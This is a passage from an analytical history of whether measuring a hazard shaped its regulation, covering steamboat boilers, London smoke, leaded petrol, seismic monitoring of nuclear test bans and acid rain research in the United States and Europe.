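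To separate the Acts' effect from this trend, they regressed the logarithm of the explosion rate on time, the average age of the fleet, how heavily loaded the boats were, and a variable marking the years from 1853 onward. The coefficient on that last variable was −1.049, which means roughly 65 per cent fewer explosions than the other variables would predict (e to the power −1.049 is about 0.35). The same calculation for deaths gives about 83 per cent fewer. A similar variable for the 1838 Act was never statistically significant.

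The 1852 estimate deserves some caution. Moving the date of the change to 1854 or 1856 gave a smaller but still significant effect, so the data cannot show exactly when safety improved. The numbers are also small, with 16 explosions in 1852 and 5 in 1853. Several safety improvements spread just before the Act, including glass water gauges, wrought-iron boiler heads and the "doctor pump", which fed the boilers while a boat was docked. However, the effect was not significant when the change was dated to 1848 or 1850, which is some evidence that these improvements do not fully explain the gain in safety.

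Langlois and colleagues also projected the earlier trend, which gave 0.0095 explosions per million person-miles for 1853, more than four times the actual rate, and 0.0037 for 1860, less than twice the actual rate. On these figures, part of the Act's effect was to bring forward improvements that would have come anyway.

The same estimates imply that explosions killed about 1,560 people on the western rivers from 1839 to 1852, between the weak law of 1838 and the strong law of 1852. If the strong law cut deaths by even half, passing it in 1838 would have saved several hundred people. Congress could have done so without new science, because the Philadelphia panel had suggested pressure tests in 1817 and the French already used them.

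#### Did the research matter more than the law?

Langlois and colleagues suggest that federal research may have done more for safety than federal regulation. Their regression cannot test this because it has no variable for research. Better boilers, more experienced crews and new scientific knowledge could each have produced the downward trend, and the data do not show which did.

The findings spread slowly, which is a reason to doubt their effect, at least in the early years. The Institute printed only 500 separate copies of its original report, which also appeared in instalments in its journal, and few people on the rivers knew of it. The Commissioner of Patents' report, issued in 1849, had a print run of 10,000. Langlois and colleagues say 1849 was arguably a watershed in popular understanding. If so, most of the benefit to working engineers came thirteen years after the research was finished,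 and even then many may not have read the report. Bernhardt quotes a captain's account of the engineer of the steamboat Knoxville, who refused to buy a pamphlet on explosions on the day his boilers blew up in 1850.

The research also did not turn smoothly into good rules, and the most scientific part of the 1852 Act seems to have been one of its weakest. Bache distrusted the ordinary safety valve and wanted a device that responded to heat. His work on fusible alloys led to the Evans safety guard, an alarm that Cadwallader Evans perfected in 1850. After the Act, the Treasury put it on hundreds of boats. Engineers called the guards "intolerable nuisances", the alloy proved troublesome, and the device had gone out of use by the early 1860s. Bernhardt thinks it apparently never worked well. Langlois and colleagues credit the Act's success especially to the pressure test, which was much simpler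 and older than the research.

### London smoke

British towns measured their smoke for about forty years before Parliament controlled it nationally. After a smoke-abatement conference in London in 1912, scientists and campaigners formed a Committee for the Investigation of Atmospheric Pollution under Napier Shaw, director of the Meteorological Office. Its standard gauges were in use from 1914. The Meteorological Office took over the work in 1917, followed in 1927 by the Department of Scientific and Industrial Research, the government's civil research body. Local councils ran most of the gauges and took part voluntarily.

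The standard gauge was a large funnel that drained into a bottle. Each month a chemist measured the tar, soot, ash and dissolved salts collected in it, and the committee published the results in tons per square mile. The results could show that one district was dirtier than another, but the gauge mainly caught coarse grit, which falls close to its source, and missed much of the fine smoke that people breathed. A monthly total could also conceal a week of very heavy pollution. John Owens, who supervised the observations, developed an instrument that drew air through white filter paper so that an observer could compare the stain with a scale of greys. In the 1930s some towns also began measuring sulphur dioxide, a gas from burning coal. None of these instruments could identify which chimney the pollution came from.

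Victorian public health laws already let local authorities prosecute factories for black smoke, and an Act of 1926 strengthened those laws. Neither covered private houses, where millions of open coal fires burned. Politicians knew these fires were smoky but were reluctant to tell voters how to heat their homes, and measuring the smoke could not remove that reluctance.

From 5 to 9 December 1952, cold, still air trapped smoke over London. Officials estimated that about 4,000 more people died than usual, and later researchers have put the number much higher. The monitoring network was most useful during this episode. Several sites in London were taking daily readings of smoke and sulphur dioxide, and when E. T. Wilkins, a government scientist, plotted them alongside daily deaths, the curves rose together. Death registers alone would have shown that something had gone badly wrong, but the readings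 made it harder to blame the deaths on the cold or influenza.

Even then, Harold Macmillan, the minister responsible for housing and local government, told the House of Commons in January 1953 that he was not convinced a further general law was needed. The press and members of Parliament kept up the pressure, and in July the government appointed a committee under the engineer Hugh Beaver. Its final report, in November 1954, estimated that domestic fires produced nearly half the country's smoke while burning only about a fifth of its coal. That estimate was central to the case for controlling household fires, and it relied on fuel-use figures, which the gauges could not supply. Gerald Nabarro, a Conservative backbencher, then introduced his own bill, but withdrew it when the government promised to introduce one. The Clean Air Act became law in July 1956.

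The Clean Air Act 1956 banned dark smoke from chimneys, with some exceptions. It defined "dark" by the Ringelmann chart, printed grids of increasing darkness that an inspector compares with the smoke by eye. It also let councils declare smoke control areas, where households could burn only smokeless fuels and could claim grants to convert their fireplaces. Councils did not need a gauge reading to enforce either rule. Coventry and Manchester had already set up small smokeless zones under local powers before the 1952 smog, so Parliament had a working model to copy. The Act did little about sulphur dioxide, despite two decades of measurements, because nobody had a cheap way to remove it.

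The gauges therefore helped the case for the Act, but there is little sign that they determined its timing or form. They were more useful afterwards. When a similar fog settled on London in December 1962, monitors recorded about as much sulphur dioxide as in 1952 but much less smoke, and the extra deaths numbered in the hundreds. This suggests that cutting smoke saved lives. The Act was not the only cause of the fall in smoke, because households were also moving to gas and electricity, which were cleaner and less trouble than coal.

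### Leaded petrol

American refiners began adding lead to petrol in the 1920s to stop engines knocking. In 1924 several workers died of lead poisoning at a New Jersey plant that made the additive. The manufacturer suspended sales, and the Surgeon General appointed a committee, which had 252 men examined, including drivers and garage workers. In 1926 the committee reported that it had no good grounds for a ban, but recommended further investigation as use of the fuel grew. Sales resumed. The federal government did little to follow up for almost forty years, and the lead and motor industries paid for most of the research. This part of the history resembles the failure that critics of measuring first describe, because a short study eased concern and no one was required to follow it up.

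The better-known measurements came much later, when limits already existed. The Clean Air Act of 1970 let the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) control fuel additives that endangered public health. In 1973 the EPA required most filling stations to sell unleaded petrol from the following year, mainly because lead ruined the catalytic converters that new cars would need. It also set a schedule for reducing the average lead content of all petrol. Manufacturers of lead additives sued, and in 1976 a federal appeals court upheld the schedule, ruling that the agency could act on a significant risk without first proving that lead from petrol had harmed particular people.

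#### The blood-lead survey

From 1976 to 1980 the National Center for Health Statistics, a federal agency, carried out its second National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey. Teams in mobile clinics examined a representative sample of Americans at 64 locations, and laboratories measured lead in the blood of nearly 10,000 of them. Average blood lead fell by about 37 per cent over the four years, from 14.6 to 9.2 micrograms per decilitre.

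Statisticians led by Joseph Annest compared this decline with the amount of lead that refiners had put into petrol, which fell by about half. The two moved closely together, but that alone would be weak evidence, because many things decline over four years. The clinics also moved from place to place, so an apparent trend might have reflected differences between towns. Annest's group adjusted for region, season, income, age and race, and the decline remained. It appeared in children and adults, and in cities and rural areas, which would be surprising if the main cause were less exposure to old paint. Control samples gave no sign that the laboratory's readings had drifted. Additive manufacturers still disputed that petrol was the cause. In 1983 a panel of outside statisticians reviewed the analysis and accepted both the decline and its strong association with petrol lead, although a survey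 of this kind could not strictly prove causation.

#### A review that changed direction

The Reagan administration had put the lead limits on a list of rules to reconsider, and in February 1982 the EPA invited comment on relaxing or abolishing them. Early findings from the survey reached the agency during the review, and in October it tightened the limits instead.

The old standard had applied to the average of all the petrol a refinery made, so a refinery that sold more unleaded petrol could put more lead into the rest. The new standard allowed 1.1 grams of lead in each gallon of leaded petrol, regardless of how much unleaded petrol the refinery made. The survey was one of several influences on the EPA's change of mind. Paediatricians and environmental groups campaigned against relaxing the limits, and the head of the EPA, Anne Gorsuch, attracted damaging publicity after reportedly telling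 a small refiner that she would not enforce the limit. Some large refiners also disliked the looser limits for their smaller competitors. The EPA still found the survey hard to explain away, because the agency's own limits had caused much of the fall in petrol lead that accompanied the fall in blood lead.

In March 1985 the EPA cut the limit to 0.5 grams per leaded gallon from July of that year and to 0.1 grams from January 1986, 91 per cent below the 1982 figure. Refineries that cut lead early could save their unused allowance or sell it to others. Agency economists had used the survey to estimate how many children the rule would bring below blood lead levels of medical concern. They put the cost in 1986 at about 600 million dollars and the benefits at roughly three times that, even without counting lower blood pressure in adults. By the survey of 1988 to 1991, average blood lead had fallen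 to 2.8 micrograms per decilitre. Petrol was not the only reason, because food manufacturers had largely stopped using lead solder in cans over the same period.

In this case, measurement led the United States to tighten an existing rule. The case does not show that the country needed a national blood survey before it could set its first lead limit. The 1973 schedule made the survey more informative by producing a large change in exposure for statisticians to study.

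### Disaster, legal authority and fit

| | Steamboats | London smoke | Leaded petrol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main measurements began | 1831 | 1914 | 1976 |
| Stronger rule | 1852 | 1956 | 1985 |
| Disaster shortly before | Several explosions | Smog of 1952 | None |
| Existing legal power | Weak inspections from 1838 | Control of factories, with homes exempt | Limits on lead from 1973 |
| What people measured | Causes of explosions and strength of metals | Soot, smoke and sulphur dioxide in the air | Lead in blood |
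| What the rule controlled | Boiler pressure, equipment and crews | Dark smoke and household fuel | Lead in petrol |

Disasters strongly influenced when legislatures acted on boilers and smoke. White (2019), in *Blood and Steam*, argues that the steamboat laws came from fear of sudden, random death and did not reflect any wider change in what Americans thought about regulation. The dates fit this argument, since the House had the Franklin Institute's report for two years and moved within weeks of the Moselle explosion. But a disaster did not guarantee a good law, as the 1838 Act shows, and the lead deaths of 1924 led to a study but no limit. The EPA made its 1982 and 1985 decisions without a disaster to prompt them.

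The difference owes a lot to legal authority. By 1982 the EPA could change the limit on lead by issuing a new regulation, and it had staff whose job was to read the evidence. Congress had the constitutional power to regulate steamboats after the Supreme Court's 1824 decision in *Gibbons v. Ogden*, but a majority in both houses still had to agree to use it, and no inspection service existed to put the findings into practice. British councils could prosecute factories but not households. In both of those cases, acting on new evidence meant persuading a legislature to take on a new kind of power, which is much harder than persuading an agency to change a limit.

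A close fit between the measurement and the rule mattered less than one might expect. The boiler pressure test fitted its rule exactly, because both used pounds per square inch, but Congress still took decades to adopt it. The EPA limited the grams of lead per gallon of petrol, which refiners could easily measure, and never set a legal limit on lead in blood. It used the blood survey to work out what a lower limit for petrol would achieve. In London the gauges had little connection to the rule, because an inspector could not use measurements of the air over the city to work out which household to visit.

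The case that measurement changed the outcome is strongest for lead, because the EPA had publicly proposed going in the opposite direction, which gives some evidence of what it might have done without the survey. For smoke, the 1952 deaths would probably have led to a law even if nobody had measured the smoke with gauges, though perhaps later. For boilers, the pressure test needed no research, and the experiments may have helped most by discrediting theories that gave both opponents and honest engineers a reason to disagree about what to do.

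## Case history: how detection limits shaped the nuclear test bans

When the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain began discussing a ban on nuclear tests in the 1950s, they could not easily rely on on-site inspectors, as regulators of steamboats and chimneys could. The Soviet government suspected that visiting inspectors would be spies, and the American government refused to sign a ban it could not check. Treaties between states also carry no fines, so the main penalty for cheating is that the other parties find out and resume testing. The value of a ban therefore depended heavily on what each government could detect from far away.

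### Telling an explosion from an earthquake

A nuclear test in the open air scatters radioactive debris and produces sound and radio waves that distant instruments can detect. A deeply buried test may release no debris, which leaves only seismic waves, the vibrations that earthquakes also produce. Analysts have to pick out the signal from the background of wind, surf and traffic, locate its source and determine whether it was an explosion. If a treaty allows tests below a certain size, they must also estimate the yield, the energy released, in kilotons (thousands of tons of TNT). The Hiroshima bomb had a yield of about 15 kilotons.

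Depth and location are enough to rule out a nuclear test for most seismic events. According to the Office of Technology Assessment's *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), a study for the US Congress, over 90 per cent of seismic events in the Soviet Union were too deep for a nuclear test or in an implausible place. For the rest, seismologists compare two kinds of wave. An explosion pushes rock outward in every direction and produces a strong P-wave, the compression wave that arrives first. An earthquake occurs when two blocks of rock slip past each other, and it produces much stronger waves along the surface. Richards and Zavales (1996), in *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT*, report that earthquakes in Nevada had surface waves more than six times as large, on average, as explosions with the same P-wave.

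Seismologists give the size of an event as a magnitude, a scale on which each extra unit means waves ten times as large. To convert magnitude (m) into yield (Y, in kilotons), they need explosions of known yield, preferably at the same site. Richards and Zavales give two formulas that researchers had worked out by the early 1990s:

- Nevada: m = 3.92 + 0.81 log Y
- The main Soviet site, in Kazakhstan: m = 4.45 + 0.75 log Y

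The formulas differ because hot rock deep beneath Nevada absorbs much of the energy, while the colder rock beneath Kazakhstan transmits it well. Nobody had either formula in 1958. Where the table lists two yields, the first is for Kazakhstan and the second is for Nevada.

| Date | Task | Magnitude | Yield (kilotons) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1958 | Identify 90 per cent of events with existing stations | 4.75, as calculated then | 20 |
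| 1958 | Do the same with a proposed global network | 4.4, as calculated then | 5, revised to 20 in 1959 |
| About 1970 | Identify shallow events worldwide | 4.5 | 1 or 5 |
| 1988 | Catch even a muffled Soviet test from outside the country | – | 10 |
| 1994 (planned) | Detect and locate events in much of Eurasia and North America | 3 to 3.5 | At most 0.05 or 0.3 |
| Now | Detect events across most of the northern continents | About 3.5 | 0.05 or 0.3 |

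### The Geneva experts and the 1963 treaty

American negotiators wanted scientists to agree on a monitoring system before any political talks. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, thought this was a way of delaying a ban, but he gave in. Experts from eight countries met in Geneva in July 1958. They had data from only one contained underground explosion, a 1.7-kiloton American test called Rainier. They settled on a British compromise of 160 to 170 land-based control posts, each with about ten seismometers.

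The agreement lasted less than five months. After more underground tests in October, American scientists concluded that the proposed network would reliably identify only explosions of 20 kilotons or more. Albert Latter, a physicist at the RAND Corporation, then calculated that setting off a bomb in a large enough cavity could make its signal up to 300 times weaker, a technique known as decoupling. A government panel soon put the likely reduction at about tenfold. Three decades later, the Office of Technology Assessment put it at a factor of 70 at low frequencies and 7 to 10 at high ones.

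A second meeting of experts, in late 1959, ended without agreement. Barth, in *Science and Politics in Early Nuclear Test Ban Negotiations*, found from the transcripts that every scientist's position matched his nationality. Soviet scientists left out readings they considered unreliable and put a 1-kiloton test at magnitude 4.2. The Americans kept all the readings and put it at 3.65. The difference matters because small earthquakes are very common. The Americans estimated that 25,000 earthquakes a year were larger than a 1-kiloton test, while the Soviets estimated 3,000.

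The later formula for Nevada gives 3.92, almost exactly halfway between the two. Barth found no sign in the records that the Soviet scientists doubted their own arguments or that Washington had told its scientists to stress disagreement. Because they had so few explosions to study, honest experts could interpret the same data quite differently.

Some American estimates of how well nuclear tests could be detected were far too pessimistic. Carl Romney, an Air Force seismologist, told Congress in 1959 that each year 100 to 500 earthquakes in the Soviet Union and China would be indistinguishable from 5-kiloton explosions. Richards and Zavales say the true number was about zero.

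Much of the argument was then about how often foreign inspectors could visit the site of a suspicious event. By early 1963 President Kennedy wanted eight to ten visits a year to Soviet territory, and Khrushchev offered two or three. That July, negotiators gave up on banning underground tests and agreed to ban tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The Limited Test Ban Treaty has no monitoring provisions, because each government expected to detect violations with its own equipment.

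Governments' ability to detect tests determined which ones the partial treaty banned, though politics also played a part. Richards and Zavales doubt that the Senate would have approved a full ban even if the two leaders had agreed on inspections. The American military chiefs supported the partial treaty on condition that extensive underground testing continued. Radioactive fallout dropped sharply, but the nuclear powers carried out more than 1,500 underground tests over the next three decades.

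### VELA Uniform

The dispute also produced a very large research programme. The US Department of Defense started VELA on 2 September 1959, according to the National Research Council's *Research Required to Support Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty Monitoring* (1997). Its seismic part, VELA Uniform, helped raise government spending on seismology more than thirtyfold. The programme included about 125 standard seismic stations, most of them outside the United States. These stations also supplied evidence for the theory that the continents move.

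By 1962 better records had cut the estimated number of shallow Soviet earthquakes above magnitude 4.75 from 100 a year to about 40. The surface-wave method came too late for the 1963 negotiations, but by the late 1960s American seismologists had the capability their government had wanted in 1963, even though nobody had built the Geneva network.

Most of the improvement in detection came from recording real underground tests, which the 1963 treaty allowed. Waiting to ban those tests therefore had some option value, but both governments also used the time to develop weapons, and no later treaty could remove the knowledge of how to build them.

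### The 150-kiloton limit

In July 1974 Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limited underground tests to 150 kilotons. Van der Vink and Paine recount in *The Politics of Verification* (1993) that the US arms control agency recommended 75 kilotons, Nixon proposed 100 in Moscow, and his defence secretary insisted on at least 150. Stations outside the Soviet Union could have monitored any of these limits, so detection did not determine the choice. In *On the Threshold Test Ban Treaties of 1974-76* (2007), one of the negotiators recalls that the delegation left the figure to the two leaders. The limit took effect only in 1976, which gave both governments time to test larger warheads first.

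Judging whether the Soviet Union kept to the limit proved harder. By the formulas above, a legal 150-kiloton test in Kazakhstan has a magnitude of about 6.1, which in Nevada would indicate about 470 kilotons. American analysts had already seen a similar error in 1965, when they used the Nevada formula on an 80-kiloton test in Alaska and got 300 kilotons.

In 1977 the Air Force's scientific reviewers accepted that a correction was needed but, to avoid missing a violation, recommended one only about half as large as the data suggested. Correcting for half the difference between the two formulas would still make the legal test look like about 265 kilotons. From 1981 to 1990 the US government repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations. The Office of Technology Assessment found that about 10 of more than 200 Soviet tests had estimates above the limit, all within the expected scatter.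 The same methods gave estimates above the limit for about as many American tests.

Meanwhile, the required accuracy rose. In 1974 American officials had accepted an uncertainty of a factor of two, meaning that 95 per cent of estimates for a 150-kiloton test would fall between 75 and 300 kilotons. In the 1980s the Reagan administration wanted a factor of 1.3, which it said a method called CORRTEX could achieve. CORRTEX measures how fast the shock wave crushes a cable buried near the bomb. The Office of Technology Assessment noted that many people believed officials had picked 1.3 only because CORRTEX could achieve it.

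Under the older standard, a 300-kiloton test already had less than one chance in 40 of measuring at or below the 150-kiloton limit, and three such tests in a row had about one chance in 64,000 of all doing so. The Office of Technology Assessment concluded that seismometers could match CORRTEX's accuracy after a few calibration explosions at the Soviet site. CORRTEX cannot detect a secret test because someone has to bury its cable beforehand. At a joint demonstration in Nevada in 1988, it reportedly measured 155 to 163 kilotons for an American test that US officials said was below the limit. The Senate finally approved the treaty in 1990.

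### A network built before the treaty

Scientists from both blocs had meanwhile been designing a monitoring system for a full ban. *The GSE Story* (Console, 2025) describes how two Swedish researchers, Ola Dahlman and Hans Israelsson, decided that occasional expert meetings would never produce a concrete result. In July 1976 the disarmament conference in Geneva set up a permanent Group of Scientific Experts to specify a global system. Diplomats would decide whether to have a ban.

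The Group ran three global trials. In 1984 stations sent summaries of their readings, such as arrival times and wave sizes, mainly over weather services' communication links. In 1991 they also sent full recordings, which data centres in Canberra, Moscow, Stockholm and Arlington, Virginia, analysed. A third trial began in January 1995 with a prototype of a single international centre. Formal treaty negotiations had started a year earlier, and negotiators had to take the Group's work into account under their mandate, which the Acronym Institute reproduces.

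The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty opened for signature in September 1996. It bans all nuclear explosions and provides for 321 monitoring stations. These include 50 primary and 120 auxiliary seismic stations, compared with 58 and 93 in the Group's 1994 plan for its third trial. The other stations detect sound in the air and oceans or sample the air for radioactive material. The treaty cannot enter into force until 44 named states ratify it, and several have not, including the United States and China. The US Senate voted it down in 1999, after opponents questioned both the monitoring and whether American weapons would stay reliable without testing.

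Governments built most of the network anyway. It detected all six nuclear tests that North Korea announced between 2006 and 2017. More than 20 stations recorded the first test, which had a yield of less than a kiloton and a magnitude of about 4.1, even though the network was far from complete. About two weeks later, a station in northern Canada picked up traces of radioactive xenon, which confirmed that the explosion was nuclear. The network found no such gas after the 2009 test, so the evidence that the explosion was nuclear came from its size and North Korea's announcement.

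North Korea's largest test, in 2017, had a magnitude of about 6.1. Published estimates of its yield commonly range from about 100 to 250 kilotons, partly because no outsider has calibrated the site or knows the exact depth. North Korea's tests were fairly easy to detect because it used one known site and wanted the world to notice. There has been no confirmed attempt to hide a test from the network by decoupling. Treaty members also cannot order an on-site inspection until the treaty is in force.

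### Readiness and delay

Console, who took part in the Group's work, presents that work as the origin of the 1996 monitoring system. The similarity between the trial network and the treaty's network supports this. The Group had less influence on the treaty's timing. The Soviet Union stopped testing in 1990 and declared a moratorium in 1991, and the US Congress imposed one in 1992, all before the prototype centre opened. Without the Group's designs, negotiators might have needed several more years, or they might have signed first and worked out the monitoring later.

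On the other reading, doubts about monitoring mainly gave opponents a reason to wait. Seismologists reached the standard of 1963 in the late 1960s, nearly 30 years before the full ban. Van der Vink and Paine argue that American officials exaggerated the uncertainties to avoid further limits. Paine worked for the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group that had set up its own seismic stations near the Soviet test site, so he was not neutral. But Frank Gaffney, who had recently left a senior Pentagon post, likewise wrote in 1988 that some officials welcomed long discussions of CORRTEX because they made it easier to resist a full ban. The Reagan administration also said openly that some testing would remain necessary for as long as the country relied on nuclear weapons to deter attack, an objection that better seismometers could not remove.

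As VELA's results improved, American negotiators reduced the number of inspections they wanted, from 20 a year in 1961 to 8 to 10 by early 1963. This does not fit the stronger claim that each advance in monitoring raised the standard of proof. Kennedy wanted a treaty, whereas Reagan opposed further limits and his officials asked for more verification. A government's standard of proof seems to have depended more on how much it wanted limits on testing than on how good the instruments were.

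Detection limits also had less influence on the scope of the later treaties. In 1974 governments could have monitored a much lower limit than the one they chose, and in 1996 they banned even explosions too small to detect. *Seismic verification of underground explosions* calls a verifiable full ban a contradiction. The Office of Technology Assessment accepted in 1988 that some tests would always be too small to detect, but thought a ban could still be worthwhile if its benefits outweighed the importance of those tests. That disagreement continues. In 2019 the head of the US Defense Intelligence Agency said that Russia was probably not keeping to a complete halt in testing. The alleged explosions were too small for the global network to confirm or rule out.

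## Paired comparisons: acid rain and ship emissions

The histories of boilers, smoke, leaded petrol and nuclear tests each followed a single course, so nobody can observe how they would have gone with a different measurement programme. A paired comparison partly addresses this by examining how two authorities handled the same problem in the same years. In the 1980s, power stations in Ohio and Yorkshire both burned coal and emitted sulphur dioxide, and scientists on both continents read the same journals. Today, many cargo ships report their fuel use to two authorities. If the outcomes differ between authorities, the chemistry and the technology are unlikely to be the reason.

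Pairing does not control for politics, because the two authorities have different laws, voters and industries. Any of these might explain a difference that looks like an effect of measurement. The authorities also influence each other, so neither shows what would have happened without the other's programme. Comparing two cases that differ in so many ways is more useful for ruling out explanations than for proving one.

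### Ten years of American research on acid rain

Coal contains sulphur, which becomes sulphur dioxide when the coal burns and then sulphuric acid in the air. The acid falls in rain, snow and dust, often hundreds of miles away, and kills fish in lakes whose surrounding soils cannot neutralise it. American limits in the 1970s made the problem worse because they applied to the concentration of sulphur dioxide in local air. According to *The SO2 Allowance Trading System* (Schmalensee and Stavins, 2012), electricity companies met them by building more than 400 tall chimneys, which spread the gas over distant forests and lakes.

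In June 1980 Congress passed the Acid Precipitation Act, which set up a ten-year study of the causes and effects of acid rain. Several federal agencies ran the study jointly as the National Acid Precipitation Assessment Program (NAPAP). Riordan, an official who managed part of the research at the EPA, reports in *Acid Deposition* that the program's annual budget rose from $17.4 million in 1983 to $85.6 million in 1987.

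Two months after the Act, the United States and Canada agreed to negotiate a treaty on cross-border air pollution, and appointed joint groups of scientists to prepare it. The scientists agreed that sulphur from the air had acidified a few hundred American lakes and about 100 Canadian ones, but disagreed about the thousands of lakes that nobody had sampled. The Canadians were willing to extrapolate from the lakes they had studied. The Americans replied that soils and rocks varied too much, and that nearby smelters might have damaged some of the sampled lakes.

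The Canadians also wanted to recommend a limit of 20 kilograms of sulphate per hectare per year, because they had found no acidic lakes where less than that fell in rain and snow. The Americans pointed to Scandinavian lakes that had turned acidic at 10 kilograms. The Americans preferred to estimate how many lakes would be acidic at each level from 10 to 40 and let politicians choose the limit. The talks broke down in 1982.

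The American objections were scientifically reasonable, but they also suited a government that opposed controls. In *A View of NAPAP from North of the Border*, Schindler (1992) alleges that under President Reagan the United States replaced experienced members of its team with junior scientists, almost all of whom doubted that acid rain was a problem. Schindler, a Canadian lake ecologist, had a stake in the dispute because American sulphur fell on Canadian lakes and NAPAP had turned down a project that would have brought American scientists into his experiments.

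Congress was divided by region. Members from New England, New York, Minnesota and Wisconsin wanted power stations to cut their emissions. Reagan and members from midwestern states with high-sulphur coal opposed this, putting the cost at up to $4 billion a year. Before deciding, they wanted to do more research and see what a 27 per cent fall in emissions between 1974 and 1980 would achieve.

Riordan describes putting research first as a deliberate decision that relied on three assumptions: that important gaps in knowledge remained, that a ten-year programme could close many of them, and that widespread damage was unlikely within five to ten years. In terms of the earlier worked example, these concern how long measuring would take and how much harm would happen meanwhile, but not q, the probability that the government would act on a bad result. The researchers had a deadline for their reports,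 but Congress did not have to decide anything when it received them, so the programme had no trigger.

### A late report

NAPAP did answer the question that had divided the Americans and Canadians. From 1984, teams in helicopters took water from a statistical sample of lakes, so researchers could estimate how many were acid without extrapolating from known trouble spots. Another group drilled into the mud on lake beds. Different species of microscopic algae live in water of different acidity, so the fossils in each dated layer showed how acid the lake had been at the time. In the Adirondack Mountains of New York, the fossils showed that many of the most sensitive lakes had become more acid during the twentieth century. The timing matched acid rain rather than changes in land use.

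The interim assessment of September 1987 damaged the programme's reputation. Its executive summary stated that few lakes had suffered, counting only those below pH 5 as damaged. On the pH scale, a lower number means more acid, and each whole step is a tenfold change. Studies had already found biological damage beginning at about pH 6. Schindler's group had deliberately acidified a Canadian lake from pH 6.5 to 5.05, and the lake lost about a third of its species. Under NAPAP's cut-off, it would have counted as undamaged. The summary also left out the results from the Adirondack mud. The programme's director, J. Laurence Kulp, resigned, and a NAPAP representative later retracted the summary at a congressional hearing.

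Under a new director, NAPAP produced a final report of more than 6,000 pages. The report adopted the pH 6 threshold and concluded that acid rain had caused 75 per cent of the acid lakes and 47 per cent of the acid streams in the eastern United States. It also predicted that lakes would recover fairly quickly if emissions fell. Reason's *No Pap* (1990) instead emphasised that only 4 per cent of the sampled lakes were acid and that the researchers had found no evidence of harm to crops. The two sets of findings were compatible, so supporters and opponents of controls could both cite the programme.

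The main bills passed before the final reports came out because of missed deadlines and impatient legislators, according to Levin (1992) in *Orchestrating Environmental Research and Assessment*. The Senate passed its bill in April 1990 and the House in May, and President George H. W. Bush signed the Clean Air Act Amendments that November.

The politicians who could block the law had changed more than the science had. In January 1989, Bush, who had promised action during his campaign, succeeded Reagan. The same month, George Mitchell replaced Robert Byrd as Senate majority leader. Byrd represented West Virginia, a coal state, while Mitchell represented Maine, whose lakes were downwind of the Midwest.

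The research also had little influence on the size of the cut. The law aimed to reduce annual emissions to 10 million tons below their 1980 level. Schmalensee and Stavins explain that officials set the target at roughly the point beyond which further cuts would become much more expensive. The cut also had to be large enough to satisfy environmental groups and fulfill Bush's promise. Officials had no credible estimates of the economic benefits of different targets, even though the government had spent ten years and more than $500 million studying the damage.

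### Was the programme worth it?

In *NAPAP*, Milton Russell of the University of Tennessee, who had chaired the programme's oversight board, judged the programme's influence on the 1990 law "virtually nil". He blamed researchers for failing to turn their findings into usable advice in time, and politicians for wanting a law more than a full explanation of the issues. The board's ten members, including Kenneth Arrow, co-author of the 1974 paper on irreversible development, concluded that the country should not have many more NAPAPs.

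Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan of New York, who had sponsored the 1980 Act, agreed that NAPAP was late and had little influence. But in *Acid precipitation and scientific fallout*, he defended it for leaving ten years of data that later researchers could use to judge what the law achieved. Schindler called NAPAP a "mediocre return" on $570 million and accused officials of using the slogan "not enough is known" to justify both lavish research and delay.

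Other accounts give the programme more credit. Johnson, in *Confronting Acid Rain*, treats the new pollution rules as the programme's product, which is hard to reconcile with the dates. Russell's own 1992 essay, *Lessons from NAPAP*, was more favourable than his other verdict and credited the programme with helping the country decide. The two verdicts are compatible if the research influenced the general debate but not the text of the law. By the mid-1980s few scientists doubted that acid rain was damaging lakes or that coal-fired power stations were the main source of the sulphur.

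Part of the trouble was that the research followed the pollution from the chimney to the lake, as Janetos, who worked on the programme at the EPA, recalls in *Lessons Learned From the Acid Deposition Research Experience*. Most of the early money therefore went to atmospheric science, although politicians mainly wanted to know how many lakes and forests were in danger and whether the damage would get worse. Ecological fieldwork started last, even though it takes longer. Janetos says that the details of most of the atmospheric research played no significant part in the debate over the law.

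It is hard to say how much the programme delayed controls. Reagan and the coal states opposed controls because of their cost and could have blocked them without any research. NAPAP gave these opponents a more respectable argument, and it may have persuaded some undecided members of Congress to wait. Once the White House and the Senate leadership changed, the unfinished research did not hold up the law.

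### Europe's shared measurements

In 1947 a Swedish researcher set up a network of rain collectors to find out how much fertiliser crops received from the air, and other European countries joined from 1954. In 1967 Svante Odén, another Swede, used these records to argue that rain across Europe was becoming more acid. According to *Acid rain and air pollution* (Grennfelt, Engleryd and colleagues, 2019), delegates at the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, still regarded sulphur dioxide as a local problem that tall chimneys would solve. The Swedish delegate changed their minds by reminding them that fallout from Chinese nuclear tests had drifted between continents.

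Eleven countries then measured and modelled the movement of sulphur across western Europe. They put the results into tables that they called "blame matrices", in which each row was a country that emitted sulphur and each column a country that received it. The calculation behind such a table is

D_j = b_j + Σ a_ij E_i

Here D_j is the sulphur falling on country j, E_i is the amount country i emits, a_ij is the fraction of E_i that lands in j, and b_j is the background from unidentified sources. With these numbers, a Norwegian negotiator could work out how much less acid would fall on Norway if Britain cut its emissions by a third.

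The project reported in 1977 that emissions from other European countries measurably affected the air in every country in Europe. A permanent monitoring network, EMEP, started the same year. In 1979 governments from both sides of the Iron Curtain signed a Convention on Long-range Transboundary Air Pollution that included the network, and in 1984 they agreed on how to pay for it. EMEP's scientists therefore reported regularly to the body that would negotiate limits, whereas NAPAP reported infrequently, and to a group of federal agencies.

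#### From 30 per cent to critical loads

A 1985 protocol to the convention set the first European limit. Signatories had to reduce their sulphur emissions, or the amount crossing their borders, by at least 30 per cent between 1980 and 1993. A group of willing countries had settled on this round number, which was the same for everyone and was not derived from the blame matrices.

West Germany's support, which mattered greatly, came from alarm about forests. In 1980 the German scientist Bernhard Ulrich warned that sulphur was changing forest soils, and newspapers printed many photographs of dying trees. Grennfelt and colleagues say the alarms were often exaggerated and researchers struggled to establish whether acid rain was the only cause. So some European governments acted on weaker evidence than the United States was demanding at the time. Britain, Poland and the United States declined to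 sign the protocol.

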